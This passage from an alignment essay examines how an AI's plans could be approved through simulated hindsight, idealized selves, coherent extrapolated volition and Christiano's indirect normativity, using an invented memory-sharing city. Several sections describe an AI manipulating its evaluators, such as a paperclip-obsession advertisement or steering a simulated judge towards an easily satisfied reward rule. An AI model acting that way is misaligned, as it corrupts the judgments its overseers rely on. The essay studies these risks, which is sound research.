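In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues explicitly assume that the customer's preferences θ are constant and that the way the environment changes is "unaffected by the AI's output". Both assumptions are reasonable for televisions, because talking about a television doesn't alter it and rarely alters whether someone needs 8K. But a plan for a new way of life is meant to change the environment, and living in the new one would probably change θ as well.

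They also prove that a long enough period of hindsight gets arbitrarily close to the full value of an outcome. If hindsight stops after *N* steps, the error is at most

γᴺ⁺¹(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − γ),

where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. For a television this is hardly a constraint, because the buyer learns almost everything when she switches it on. For a city, suppose that each year is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95. The most anyone could get is 20, and after ten years the possible error is still 11.4. Getting it below 1.5 takes fifty years. The proof also assumes that people correctly assess the rewards they have received so far, which is doubtful for residents who may have adapted to the city or become attached to it.

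### Who predicts and who judges

An argument from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the guarded diamond, seems to favor the opposite approach, in which people evaluate plans in foresight because hindsight reintroduces the risk of subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that can show people an advertisement that would make them obsessed with paperclips. People who saw the predicted result beforehand would reject the advertisement because they don't want that future, but if they judged the result afterwards, they would be delighted with it. Having the AI honestly report everything it knows wouldn't solve this, because the people in that future really would be delighted.

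The two camps disagree less than their terms suggest. Liang and colleagues use "foresight" to mean that the person giving the rating has to guess the outcome. In the paperclip argument, an AI predicts the outcome, and people judge the prediction before anyone acts on it.

| Method | Who predicts the outcome | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | The customer | The customer, after the advice |
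| RLHS | The world model | The customer, after the advice and the simulated outcome |
| Foresight evaluation of a plan | The world model | People today, before anyone carries it out |
| Hindsight verdict on a proposed world | The world model | A simulated resident, after the plan may have changed her |

RLHS is much closer to foresight evaluation than to the hindsight verdict in the last row. Both RLHS and foresight evaluation show people the results instead of asking them to predict them, and do so while those people still want what they wanted at the start. The shopping results are good evidence for doing that, but not evidence that Ana's 85, given after ten years in the city, is more reliable than her 30. The nearest equivalent of RLHS would show the present Ana simulated scenes from those ten years and ask her to score the city again.

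However, Ana might watch all of it and still not know what to think. She sees residents laughing at a funeral, and can't tell whether they have lost respect for the dead or are sharing one of the dead man's memories. A simulated resident tells her they are sharing a memory and that everyone is very happy. If Ana accepts this and raises her score, she is again relying on the verdict of someone the city has changed, even though she is officially the judge.

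One proposed way around this is to look only a short distance ahead. People in 2028 decide whether 2029 looks good, people in 2029 decide the same about 2030, and AI protects them while they learn. Defenders say this is no worse than how people already run their lives, which seems roughly right, though small changes can still add up to an unwelcome one. The approach also requires the city to be built gradually, so it can't help a planner that needs a decision on the finished city now.

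Another option is to ask a simulated Ana who has spent the ten years somewhere else. She may have learned a lot, and living in the city can't have swayed her. This deals with the paperclip problem, but she has no more experience of shared memories than Ana has today.

Designers could also show reviewers something like camera footage and leave out the residents' own reports on how well things are going. The planner would then have to change what visibly happens in the city, which is harder to do unnoticed than making residents write cheerful reviews. Footage would be fairly good at showing hunger, violence or people trying to leave, but bad at showing this city's main attraction, because a film of Ana remembering her neighbour's wedding would show only a woman sitting quietly.

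## The verdict of an idealized self

Ana's third score, 55, comes from the reflective version of her, who has studied the memory-sharing city but never lived there. The city can't have swayed her, but her score depends on how the designers choose to idealize her. Philosophers have long appealed to judges like her, usually to explain what "right" or "good" means. Their arguments bear directly on how much weight to give the 55.

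### The ideal observer and the informed adviser

The simplest alternative to an idealized judge is the view that something is right for a person if that person approves of it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) rejects this view because it makes everyone infallible and reflection pointless. On that view, Ana's 30 would be correct just because she gave it, even if she had misread the description of the city. An idealized judge allows for such mistakes without requiring values that exist independently of what anybody thinks.

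In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the nonmoral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and has no personal stake or passion that could distort the reaction. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* (Taliaferro, 2005) explains that the facts are limited to nonmoral ones to keep the definition from being circular. Otherwise, we would be defining right acts as those approved of by someone who already knows which acts are right.

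Critics still find this circular, because impartiality is itself a moral ideal. They also point out that a person making a moral judgment may not care how a hypothetical stranger would react. Taliaferro describes a more modest version, in which the observer's viewpoint is the one people try to take when they think about a moral question. It would be peculiar to condemn an act while believing that you would approve of it if you were impartial, knew more, and understood how everyone affected felt. Similarly, if Ana believed that she would give the city 55 after learning more, she would find it hard to stand by her 30, though she might doubt that the simulator predicts her judgment accurately.

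Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, replaced the stranger with an improved version of the person whose good is in question. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the key passage. Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. He calls this improved person A+ and asks him "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual position.

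That last step matters because what suits A+ may not suit A. The real Ana would need a map of the city, while a fully informed Ana would not. After a century of studying the city, the reflective Ana might find it fascinating and still think that the real Ana, who is shy and likes her own company, should stay away. So the simulator should ask the reflective Ana to score the city as a home for the real Ana. A designer who just asks what she thinks of the city could get a quite different score.

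Some people who worry about powerful AI also favor idealized preferences. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) points out that the easiest way for an AI to satisfy human desires might be to rewire people so that they are perfectly satisfied lying on the ground, especially since people's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's. It recommends theories based on ideal preferences instead, a family that includes coherent extrapolated volition. Relying on an idealized self blocks the crude version of this strategy, because she judges the rewired people without having been rewired herself.

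### Detecting what is good and making it good

*Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises a version of the puzzle in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is something in my interests because my idealized self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interests? On the first reading his attitudes make it good, and on the second he detects that it is good. Both readings can produce the same verdict, but they give different reasons to trust a simulation of it.

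If the reflective Ana detects what is good, we should ask how accurate she is. We would have no special reason to use Ana, since a wiser person might do better. If two well-informed judges gave the city 55 and 20, at least one would be mistaken, and other evidence might show which. But nobody has a track record of judging cities where people share memories, and it's hard to see what a successful record would look like.

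If the idealized Ana's attitudes are what make the city good for Ana, she doesn't need a track record. Her 55 is right by definition, as long as the designers chose the right procedure and the simulator carried it out accurately. But then the judge has to be Ana, because simulating someone slightly different would show what is good for that person instead. The choice of procedure also matters much more, because if two procedures give 55 and 20, there may be no further fact about the city that shows which to believe.

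The attractive halves of these two readings can't be combined. If we trust the reflective Ana because she is so well informed, as we would trust an expert, then something beyond her answer could prove it wrong, so we can't treat it as final.

### What an idealization procedure changes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives a series of cases in which people's present attitudes seem mistaken. Five of them illustrate the main things a procedure can change. The last column gives invented scores, each showing how Ana, who originally gave the city 30, might rate it if designers made only that change to her.

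| What changes | Carlsmith's case | Ana's new score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but it is really a robot that feels nothing | 45, because she learns that residents can keep some memories private |
| Vividness | Denny plans to buy a $10,000 piano, but would give the money to charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save | 20, because she feels what it is like to recall a neighbour's worst week |
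| Reasoning errors | Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | 40, because she notices that she objects to shared memories but thinks married couples should have no secrets |
| Time | Cindy wants to raise average utility, but would switch to total utility if she worked through what her view implies | 60, because after decades of argument she cares less about privacy |
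| Unwanted desires | Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't | 75, because she loses a fear of her neighbours' opinions that she always disliked in herself |

The city needs 50 points, so it passes under two of these procedures and fails under three. Making all five changes might produce the original 55, but philosophers disagree about whether all five belong in the procedure and how far to take each one. As Murphy notes, Henry Sidgwick and Railton give the idealized person perfect or full information, while Richard Brandt requires only established facts. This difference would matter greatly in Ana's case because nobody has ever lived in the city. Hardly anything about life there is established, so Ana idealized by Brandt's standard would know little more than the real Ana does.

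Removing desires is the most contentious change. Brandt proposed cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb quotes him describing as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him, and cognitive psychotherapy may well extinguish that feeling. One could call the feeling a prejudice that he is better off without, or one could call it loyalty, in which case the procedure has removed something he valued. Ana's dread of being known too well could also be seen as either a prejudice or something she values.

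The order of the changes could matter too. Carlsmith suggests that a person might end up with very different values depending on which books she read first, even if she eventually read them all.

### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued that people who think our attitudes make things good have no good reason to idealize those attitudes. He compared idealizing to checking that your watch has a charged battery. If you want to know the time, checking makes sense, because there is a correct time and a charged watch is more likely to show it. But if the time simply was whatever your watch showed, you would have no reason to charge the battery, because any reading would be correct. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) sets out this argument and tries to answer it.

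So if there is an independent truth about whether the city is good, it makes sense to improve Ana before asking her, but if her attitudes determine whether it is good, the obvious ones to use are those she already has. People's actual desires are a bad guide to what is good for them. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Enoch agrees that idealized desires do much better, but he thinks a theory needs a rationale beyond giving better answers, and that adjusting it to match what we already believed is ad hoc.

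Enoch also considers the reply that we trust people's preferences more when they are better informed. He thinks we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value and that informed people are more likely to find it. He makes an exception for philosophers who think ordinary talk about value is confused and want to replace it with something similar but defensible. Sobel observes that many prominent defenders of idealization were doing this, which makes Enoch's conclusion much weaker than it first looks.

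Sobel also offers his own rationale. To find out which ice cream somebody likes best, a careful tester would cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure that she didn't start with toothpaste in her mouth. These steps help her react to what each flavour is really like, and they don't assume that there is a correct favourite apart from her preferences. Similarly, a desire based on false beliefs is, in a sense, a desire for something other than the actual option. If Ana gives the city 30 because she thinks residents have no private memories, she is scoring a city that the planner didn't propose.

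This seems a good answer to Enoch on facts and vividness. It does much less to justify the other changes, because taking away Ana's fear of her neighbours' opinions doesn't give her a more accurate picture of the city. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't accurately forecast what the options would be like. The philosopher Dale Dorsey makes a related complaint, that critics and defenders have both overlooked how different idealization's roles in a theory can be. Designers would probably need a separate argument for each row of the table.

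To get an accurate impression of what it is like to remember other people's lives, the reflective Ana would have to remember some of them. The more faithfully designers follow Sobel's rationale, the closer she comes to being a resident, and the harder it is to say that the city hasn't influenced her.

Another of Sobel's points looks weaker once simulation is possible. He says that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to give particular answers would hardly choose a fully informed self, because it is so hard to know what such a self would want. With a simulator, designers could run twenty procedures on Ana, look at the scores, and keep the procedure that gave the answer they were hoping for. To guard against this, they could commit to a procedure before anyone sees a score, much as the ice-cream test can be double-blind so that even its designer can't peek at the result.

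Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, where, as the title indicates, he maintains that idealizing is still a problem. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites work by Lin, who argues that an account of welfare can avoid the problem because it doesn't need idealized attitudes.

### The galaxy-sized adviser

Carlsmith is sympathetic to idealization. His best guess about ethics had been a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealization procedure. His doubts are about how much authority the idealized self deserves.

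Carlsmith thinks that a being with full information would be more like a god, though philosophers often write as if an ordinary person could acquire it with a bit of help. He imagines a version of himself, galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, full of light bouncing in complex patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something that the ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says that it is "kind of like happiness" and compares it to abstract jazz. When the ordinary Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no.

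Joe can create either the world galaxy Joe favors or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be an appalling mistake, and by assumption Joe would agree if he went through the same procedure. But Joe can't tell from this whether galaxy Joe has noticed something precious or has turned into an alien who happens to have started out as Joe.

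Railton's version of the question helps a little here, because it asks what galaxy Joe would want the ordinary Joe to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this is more limited than it sounds. My informed self can't want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want, and there must be a particular way I could rationally come to want it. What he can reasonably recommend therefore depends on what he could reliably convey to me. On this view galaxy Joe would have to keep quiet about the mirrors. That protects the ordinary Joe from incomprehensible advice, but it also loses much of the benefit of consulting someone who knows more. A reflective Ana who couldn't explain to the real Ana what was good about sharing memories would have to keep quiet too.

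Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. We could perhaps keep enhancing an ant until it had a godlike mind, but few people would think this mind had much authority over what is good for ants. Nor would many people deciding whether to put down an old dog want to consult a galaxy-sized descendant of the dog. Unlike ants and dogs, humans can at least reflect on their values and ask to be better informed. But it isn't obvious that this difference is big enough to give galaxy Joe authority over Joe.

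### Insight or hijacking

Smaller changes can cause trouble too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. He thinks of himself as an altruist, but he learns that it would convert him too. He is inclined to call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say that it had shown him a more compelling way to live. Whoever designs his idealization procedure has to decide whether he reads it.

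His other example is an experience machine that produces bliss. People who regularly spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good, because it sends such strong reward signals to their brains. But travel, good food and romantic love also work through reward signals. So these people may have an addiction they are glad to have, or they may have learned how good bliss is, and it is hard to say what would settle the question.

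One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a speaker or a pattern of pixels could convince you of anything, you should be suspicious of whatever it did convince you of. Carlsmith finds this test helpful but inadequate. People become attached to whichever town they grew up in, but we don't usually consider that brainwashing. And the egoist novel might pass the test, because it might work only as an argument for egoism.

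We can say that a speaker who persuades us that two plus two is five has misled us. If attitudes are what make things valuable, we have no such check for values. The reflective Ana's reading list will contain thousands of items that could move her score, some perhaps written by people who love the idea of the city. A designer can remove the lies fairly easily, but would struggle to say which of the honest books are the equivalent of the egoist novel.

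### Three ways to choose the procedure

Carlsmith considers whether designers could use the person's actual attitudes, her idealized attitudes, or neither to choose a procedure.

Giving people full information is the best candidate for a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever they think of it. Someone who already knows every fact can't be proved wrong by a later discovery. But information doesn't settle conflicts between things people want for their own sake. Ana, who values both privacy and closeness, could know every fact about the city and still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Designers could add a rule for making such decisions, such as requiring her to be calm and empathetic or holding a vote among a thousand copies of her. But the facts don't show why a calm Ana is a better judge than an excited one, so the designers would be relying on their own values.

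They could also try to borrow standards of reasoning from a subject like physics, where people can check which standards lead to the truth. Physicists do well to favour simple theories if the truth in physics tends to be simple. Carlsmith doesn't see why that should be a reason to favour simplicity in ethics if ethics has no independent truth to find.

An alternative is to ask Ana how she would like to be idealized. This respects her wishes, but she may be as torn about the procedure as she is about the city. Similarly, a group that can't agree on a voting system can't settle the matter by voting under the best system, because they disagree about which one that is. Asking Ana also gives her wishes about herself a strange priority over her other wishes. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer, and she also wants to be rid of that desire. Most of us hope she loses the first desire, but both are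 desires, and we need an argument for eliminating the first to satisfy the second.

Worse, her choice of procedure would then be beyond criticism, although idealization was supposed to allow for mistakes. Some people would choose a procedure that never exposed them to anything new and locked in their present beliefs. A natural objection is that they wouldn't choose this if they were better informed.

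That objection leads to the last option, which is to use whichever procedure the idealized Ana would choose, but this is circular. Suppose that after a century of reading alone, Ana would give the city 70 and recommend solitary reading as the way to find out what matters. After a century of arguing with other people, she would give it 40 and recommend argument. A designer can't tell which recommendation to follow without already knowing which procedure is right, which is what the designer was trying to find out.

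Requiring that a procedure produce someone who endorses it doesn't help, because both of these procedures do. A procedure that brainwashed Ana into caring only about paperclips might too, since she would probably believe afterward that it had corrected her values.

Designers might instead have other idealized selves check every step. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving each step of their reasoning after thinking about just that step for a thousand years. He immediately asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking, and compares the exercise to a game of naming the largest number.

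The regress is less serious for an approval signal than for a theory of value, as Carlsmith's own discussion implies. He wants a procedure whose output would constitute the truth about what is valuable, so any remaining possibility of error is a problem. A designer has limited computing power and has to stop somewhere, and may need only a procedure that Ana would rather rely on than her present self. But a score from such a procedure is advice from someone who has thought harder than Ana has, so the designer can't claim that it is correct by definition.

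### Choosing to defer

Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have authority over us only if we choose to give it to them. One of his friends was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject this self, even if every idealization procedure led to it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is just another fact, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

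Idealized selves can still be worth consulting. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and watch how different choices would turn out. The ghost has endless patience but isn't much cleverer than he is, and if it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines letting it copy and modify itself and build a whole civilization of ghosts. At first he would largely defer to them. As they became stranger, his confidence in them would fade, until deferring to them was more like deciding what to value than finding it out.

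For Ana, this suggests consulting several versions of herself, some more like her than others. A version who had spent a month asking sensible questions would know far less than one who had studied for a century, but the real Ana could follow the less informed version's reasoning and notice if it went wrong.

There is still a good case for deferring to idealized selves, even without a single correct procedure. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about much else. He might also reasonably prefer the world any of them would build to the one he would build without further reflection. If designers ran twenty procedures on Ana and nineteen produced scores below 20 for the city, building it would be reckless. But if the scores ranged from 25 to 80, the average would mostly reflect which procedures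 the designers had included.

Agreement can mislead, though. Carlsmith raises the possibility that an idea could take over every version of him as he approaches full information and still be in some sense wrong. And if one simulator produces all twenty Anas, they may agree because of the simulator's tendencies rather than Ana's.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay discussed a bolder argument for deferring, in the form of a wager. If different procedures lead to the same answer, a person who sticks to her present convictions will miss out on something important. If they lead to different answers, no answer is better than any other, so she loses nothing by deferring. The reader rejected this as a rule for everyone, I think rightly, because a person who already has firm convictions does have something to lose. If Ana gave her 30 without much conviction, she would lose little by deferring. If she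 has spent her life defending people's privacy, deferring might mean giving up what she cares about most for the sake of a somewhat arbitrary procedure. She could still accept a more conservative procedure that filled in the parts of her view she was unsure of and left that conviction unchanged.

In the four-step proposal, however, the verdict is more than advice, because the city goes ahead if the score is above 50. Somebody has to decide beforehand to give the reflective Ana that power, and if it is the real Ana, she has to rely on her current judgment. She may well be better at deciding whether to trust her reflective self than at judging the city. She has never had anyone else's memories, but she has changed her mind after long conversations and has some idea which of them she was right to trust.

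## Proposals that define approval as the output of simulated reflection

A designer who relies on the reflective Ana needs a procedure that produces her verdict. Eliezer Yudkowsky described one in 2004, and Paul Christiano described two more, one in 2012 and one with colleagues in 2021. In all three, a plan counts as good if simulated reflection would end in approval of it, and the AI has to work out what the result would be.

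### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and thinks that someone who hands Fred box A hasn't helped him.

Two of Yudkowsky's reasons match the two kinds of verdict. Fred would look back and wish he had chosen B, which is a hindsight verdict. He would also have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was, which is a reflective verdict. The two verdicts agree about the diamond, so it hardly matters which one a helper uses. They differ on the memory-sharing city, at 85 and 55, and Yudkowsky's definition builds mainly on the reflective verdict.

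The case gets harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and somebody asks him to write the code of a safe superintelligence. He would need years of education and answers to moral questions he has never heard of. Different possible Freds would write different code after that education, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them. Yet he already has some relevant wishes. Even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system with them.

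The procedure takes in information about humankind, possibly including complete readouts of people's brains, along with whatever else the AI knows. It then applies what Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, a set of rules for working out what those people would want under better conditions. It returns the wishes they would largely share, and the AI acts on those. His definition has eight parts:

- *Knew more.* The AI corrects false beliefs, as with the diamond.
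- *Thought faster.* This also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred wants to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, and Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
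- *Had grown up farther together.* The AI simulates people influencing one another, instead of each person thinking alone in a padded cell.
- *Converges rather than diverges.* Where the future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI leaves their options open.
- *Cohere rather than interfere.* The AI acts where many people's wishes agree and few people strongly object.
- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* The AI leaves out any desire that the person wouldn't want it to count.
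- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

The last two parts let people's own wishes shape the procedure, which leads to the circularity Carlsmith described. Yudkowsky also does not specify the dynamic itself, calling it "something complicated" that people would have to teach to an AI. He jokes that a program could have the same name if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and read his wishes from its waving leaves.

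He suggests three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he calls them ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability. If a hundred extrapolations of Ana gave the city scores from 25 to 80, her volition would have a lot of spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a short-distance result once she heard the explanation, need a long education before a medium-distance result seemed obvious, and find a long-distance result incomprehensible.

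All three weaken a "yes" faster than they weaken a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down, instead of guessing.

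This caution makes coherent extrapolated volition a poor way to get an unfamiliar city approved. The reflective Ana could block the city with an objection the real Ana didn't understand, but her enthusiasm would count for little unless she could explain it. Carroll and colleagues' rule that every self must agree has a similar effect.

Yudkowsky doesn't think people should extrapolate each other like this. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks Fred's answer should stand, because people are bad at extrapolating and too eager to interfere with others for their own good. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a machine powerful enough to grant any wish, since it could kill Fred by doing exactly what he asked. The exception makes sense only if the machine extrapolates much better than people do, and people would have to teach it how.

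Yudkowsky has also set strict conditions on when anyone should try coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says to attempt it with a superintelligence only if the builders are extremely confident that they can align the system with a very complicated goal. Their first advanced AI should carry out limited tasks instead, and coherent extrapolated volition might be what everyone involved agrees to try with the second. A 2023 note signed with his initials adds that the proposal is probably not a good move for humans of ordinary intelligence, even if they had a long time to deliberate.

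Testing the procedure is awkward too. If it gave an absurd answer, its builders would suspect they had defined it badly and try again. But Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. If the builders can reject answers they dislike, they can also steer the future towards their own preferences, and preventing that is part of the proposal's appeal.

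### A mathematically defined person

Yudkowsky left the dynamic vague, but Christiano (2012) tried to specify a procedure exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is good, instead of a list of good things. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his version was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

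The construction has four steps:

1. Researchers record a person's brain in detail. The recordings, together with a rule for finding a mathematical model that explains them, define a hypothetical copy of her, called *H*.
2. A second definition, *T*, gives *H* an idealized computer with unlimited power.
3. *H* deliberates for as long as she likes. She can create colleagues, and she can simulate whole worlds.
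4. She returns an answer, which defines *U*, the utility that the AI tries to maximize.

In the forum discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano describes a hypothetical person who does whatever she likes, which may include simulating the AI, and then outputs a single number that the AI tries to control. She could give a high number if the AI built a good city, or if it replaced itself with a different sort of AI that she trusted more. This is more flexible than a utility function, a rule that scores every possible world, which is how people usually summarize her answer.

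No real computer could run this process, so the AI is only meant to reason about what it would probably produce. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares *U* to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but complicated to compute exactly. Nobody needs the exact figure to know that it is more than a million. Similarly, an AI could be confident that Ana would not favour torture after a million years of thought, even if it had no idea what else she would conclude.

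This kind of reasoning works for conclusions that almost any sensible process of reflection would reach, but it helps much less with the city, which needs 50 points to pass. Whether Ana ends up at 45 or 55 could depend on details of her deliberation that the AI can't work out without coming close to simulating it. One commenter worried that if the AI needed enormous computing power to find out what *U* was, it might consume everything within reach to get it.

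Another commenter doubted that the AI could manage even the easy cases. Suppose the definition replaced the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse, and an instruction to recover the recordings by trying every possibility. The new definition would still describe the same person, and we would still be sure that she opposed torture, but an AI that had only the definition could learn nothing about her. Christiano hoped that an AI would notice how well people predict each other, and would watch or ask them. The commenter replied that it would need a usable model of people before it could do that.

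This objection looks weaker now than it did in 2012. Language models learn a great deal about people from text, and such a model could easily predict that Ana would condemn torture. The model would still have to connect that knowledge to a formal definition based on brain scans.

### Keeping the AI out and the person sane

The AI aims for a high score, and the hypothetical person chooses the rule that produces it. If she predicts what the AI would do under different rules, its behaviour affects her choice even though they never communicate. A commenter feared that the AI could use this influence to make her choose a rule that was easy to satisfy, and thought this risk was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. For instance, the AI might be disposed to cooperate only with people who chose such a rule.

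Someone else replied that the process should take no input, and that the people inside should avoid simulating the AI for the same reason they should avoid simulating any other dangerous AI. Christiano partly agreed, but said that once the people inside are powerful enough, they should let the AI in, because that is how they control it. They could also watch it reason about them before deciding on its reward. This is sensible, but it relies on the people inside knowing when they are powerful enough, and nobody outside can step in if they get it wrong.

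Her reflection could also go wrong without the AI causing it. One commenter imagined kidnapping someone and making him spend the rest of his life in a box, deciding whether to cure another man's cancer. After ten years, the captive might be mentally ill and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would first create an extremely pleasant environment for herself and a community to work with.

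A pleasant environment could also be dangerous, because she might start by creating an attractive companion and end up putting off the question forever. Her first decisions about her surroundings could change her character and so affect all her later decisions. Another commenter thought it far too hard for one person to set up a productive society of simulated people while keeping everyone's values, including her own, from drifting. If human values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people might instruct the AI to look after them instead of us.

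Christiano himself raised a related problem. Anyone who had an apparently infinite computer would soon realize that she was in a hypothetical situation, and he expected that realizing this would change his own views on the moral importance of hypothetical people. If Ana realized this, she might care more about the simulated people around her than about the real people whose city she was supposed to judge.

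Building the model of Ana's brain also involves moral choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But knowing what it is like to be hungry may be part of why people care about others who suffer. Designers could let Ana get hungry and forbid her to decide anything until she has eaten, but they would have to defend that choice too.

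About a decade later, Tamsin Leake proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval, a variant that doesn't need the brain scan. A real person receives a file containing a question and has a fixed period, such as a week, to write a file containing an answer. Leake defines the AI's goal in terms of what the person would have written if the first file had contained a different question. An answer can lead to further questions, so many short intervals can add up to a very long deliberation. One interval really happens, which ties the definition to an actual person. The others are hypothetical, and a person who received a question about the fate of the world might well guess that she was in a hypothetical interval.

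### The chain of delegates

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues began with how a person would like the next 24 hours to go, which she can judge today. They assumed that the AI honestly answers simple questions about the futures it predicts, which is itself a difficult problem.

Suppose that on Monday the AI predicts several versions of Tuesday's Ana. One has eaten dinner, slept well and talked about the city with a sceptical friend. Another missed dinner and spent the evening with the city's sales staff. Monday's Ana says which of these women she would rather leave the decision to, which she can do without knowing what to think of the city. She picks the first. The AI then predicts which version of Wednesday's Ana that woman would pick, and repeats this step until it reaches an Ana who has had years to learn and think. It chooses what to do on Monday by predicting how much that last Ana would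 like each plan.

By default Ana chooses a near-future version of herself, because she trusts people who are similar to her. She could choose someone else at any point, perhaps because she was about to die or thought another person would decide more wisely. The candidates are people who might really exist in the worlds the AI is considering, with meals, friends and jobs, which avoids much of what could go wrong for somebody alone with an infinite computer.

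This approach may still face the problem that a simulated person can realize she is hypothetical. To find out whom Tuesday's Ana would choose, the AI has to predict her answer to a question that the real Ana may never hear. If people aren't normally asked to choose their successors, an Ana who is asked could infer that she is only a prediction, and she might answer differently because of it. Designers could reduce this risk by regularly asking the real Ana such questions, so that being asked would not be evidence that she is a prediction.

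Small errors could also build up along the chain. Suppose each link is 99.9% faithful, so that every day there is a 0.1% chance that the next Ana has gone off course in a way Monday's Ana would reject if she understood it. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the chain is still on course after a year is

0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69.

After ten years, the chance that the chain is still on course is under 3%. For that chance to be 90%, the daily error rate could be at most about 1 in 35,000.

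People do correct some of their mistakes, though. If an Ana who has gone off course has a 1% chance each day of finding her way back, the chance of being on course settles at about 91%, however long the chain gets. Recovery depends on whether a later Ana could notice the error. She would probably notice that she had misread a report about the city, but she might never notice that someone had gradually taught her to stop caring about privacy.

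Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk in ordinary life, which is a fair point about Ana's own mistakes. But in the chain, the AI has to predict Tuesday's choice instead of Ana making it herself, so each link can add a prediction error to any error in her judgment.

They think an AI mostly needs to understand that people in the distant future will want to be safe and to have influence over what happens, and they don't expect it to predict those people's opinions in any detail. The AI can then protect people, acquire resources on their behalf and wait for them to work out what they want. This makes the chain more plausible, but also less useful for approving the city. An AI that followed it would probably wait for the real Ana to make up her mind rather than build the city based on a predicted score.

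Ana would miss some changes at every link in the chain. On Monday, she would see nothing wrong with a Tuesday on which she watched an advertisement for the city like the one for paperclips. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible Tuesdays that look equally good to her. If only one advertisement in a thousand leads her to love the city, the AI should give little weight to the Ana who saw that one. This comparison doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement works, or even to know that it was manipulative.

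The drawback is that this treats any unusual conclusion as suspect, including one that Ana reached because she read an unusually good book. The usual conclusion can also be wrong. In their example, people would slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres and stay sane only in the normal one, so averaging over atmospheres would make madness look like the correct result of reflection. To avoid this, they would favour conditions similar to those humans are adapted to. A city of shared memories is very different from those conditions, so Ana would have to do most of her thinking somewhere else.

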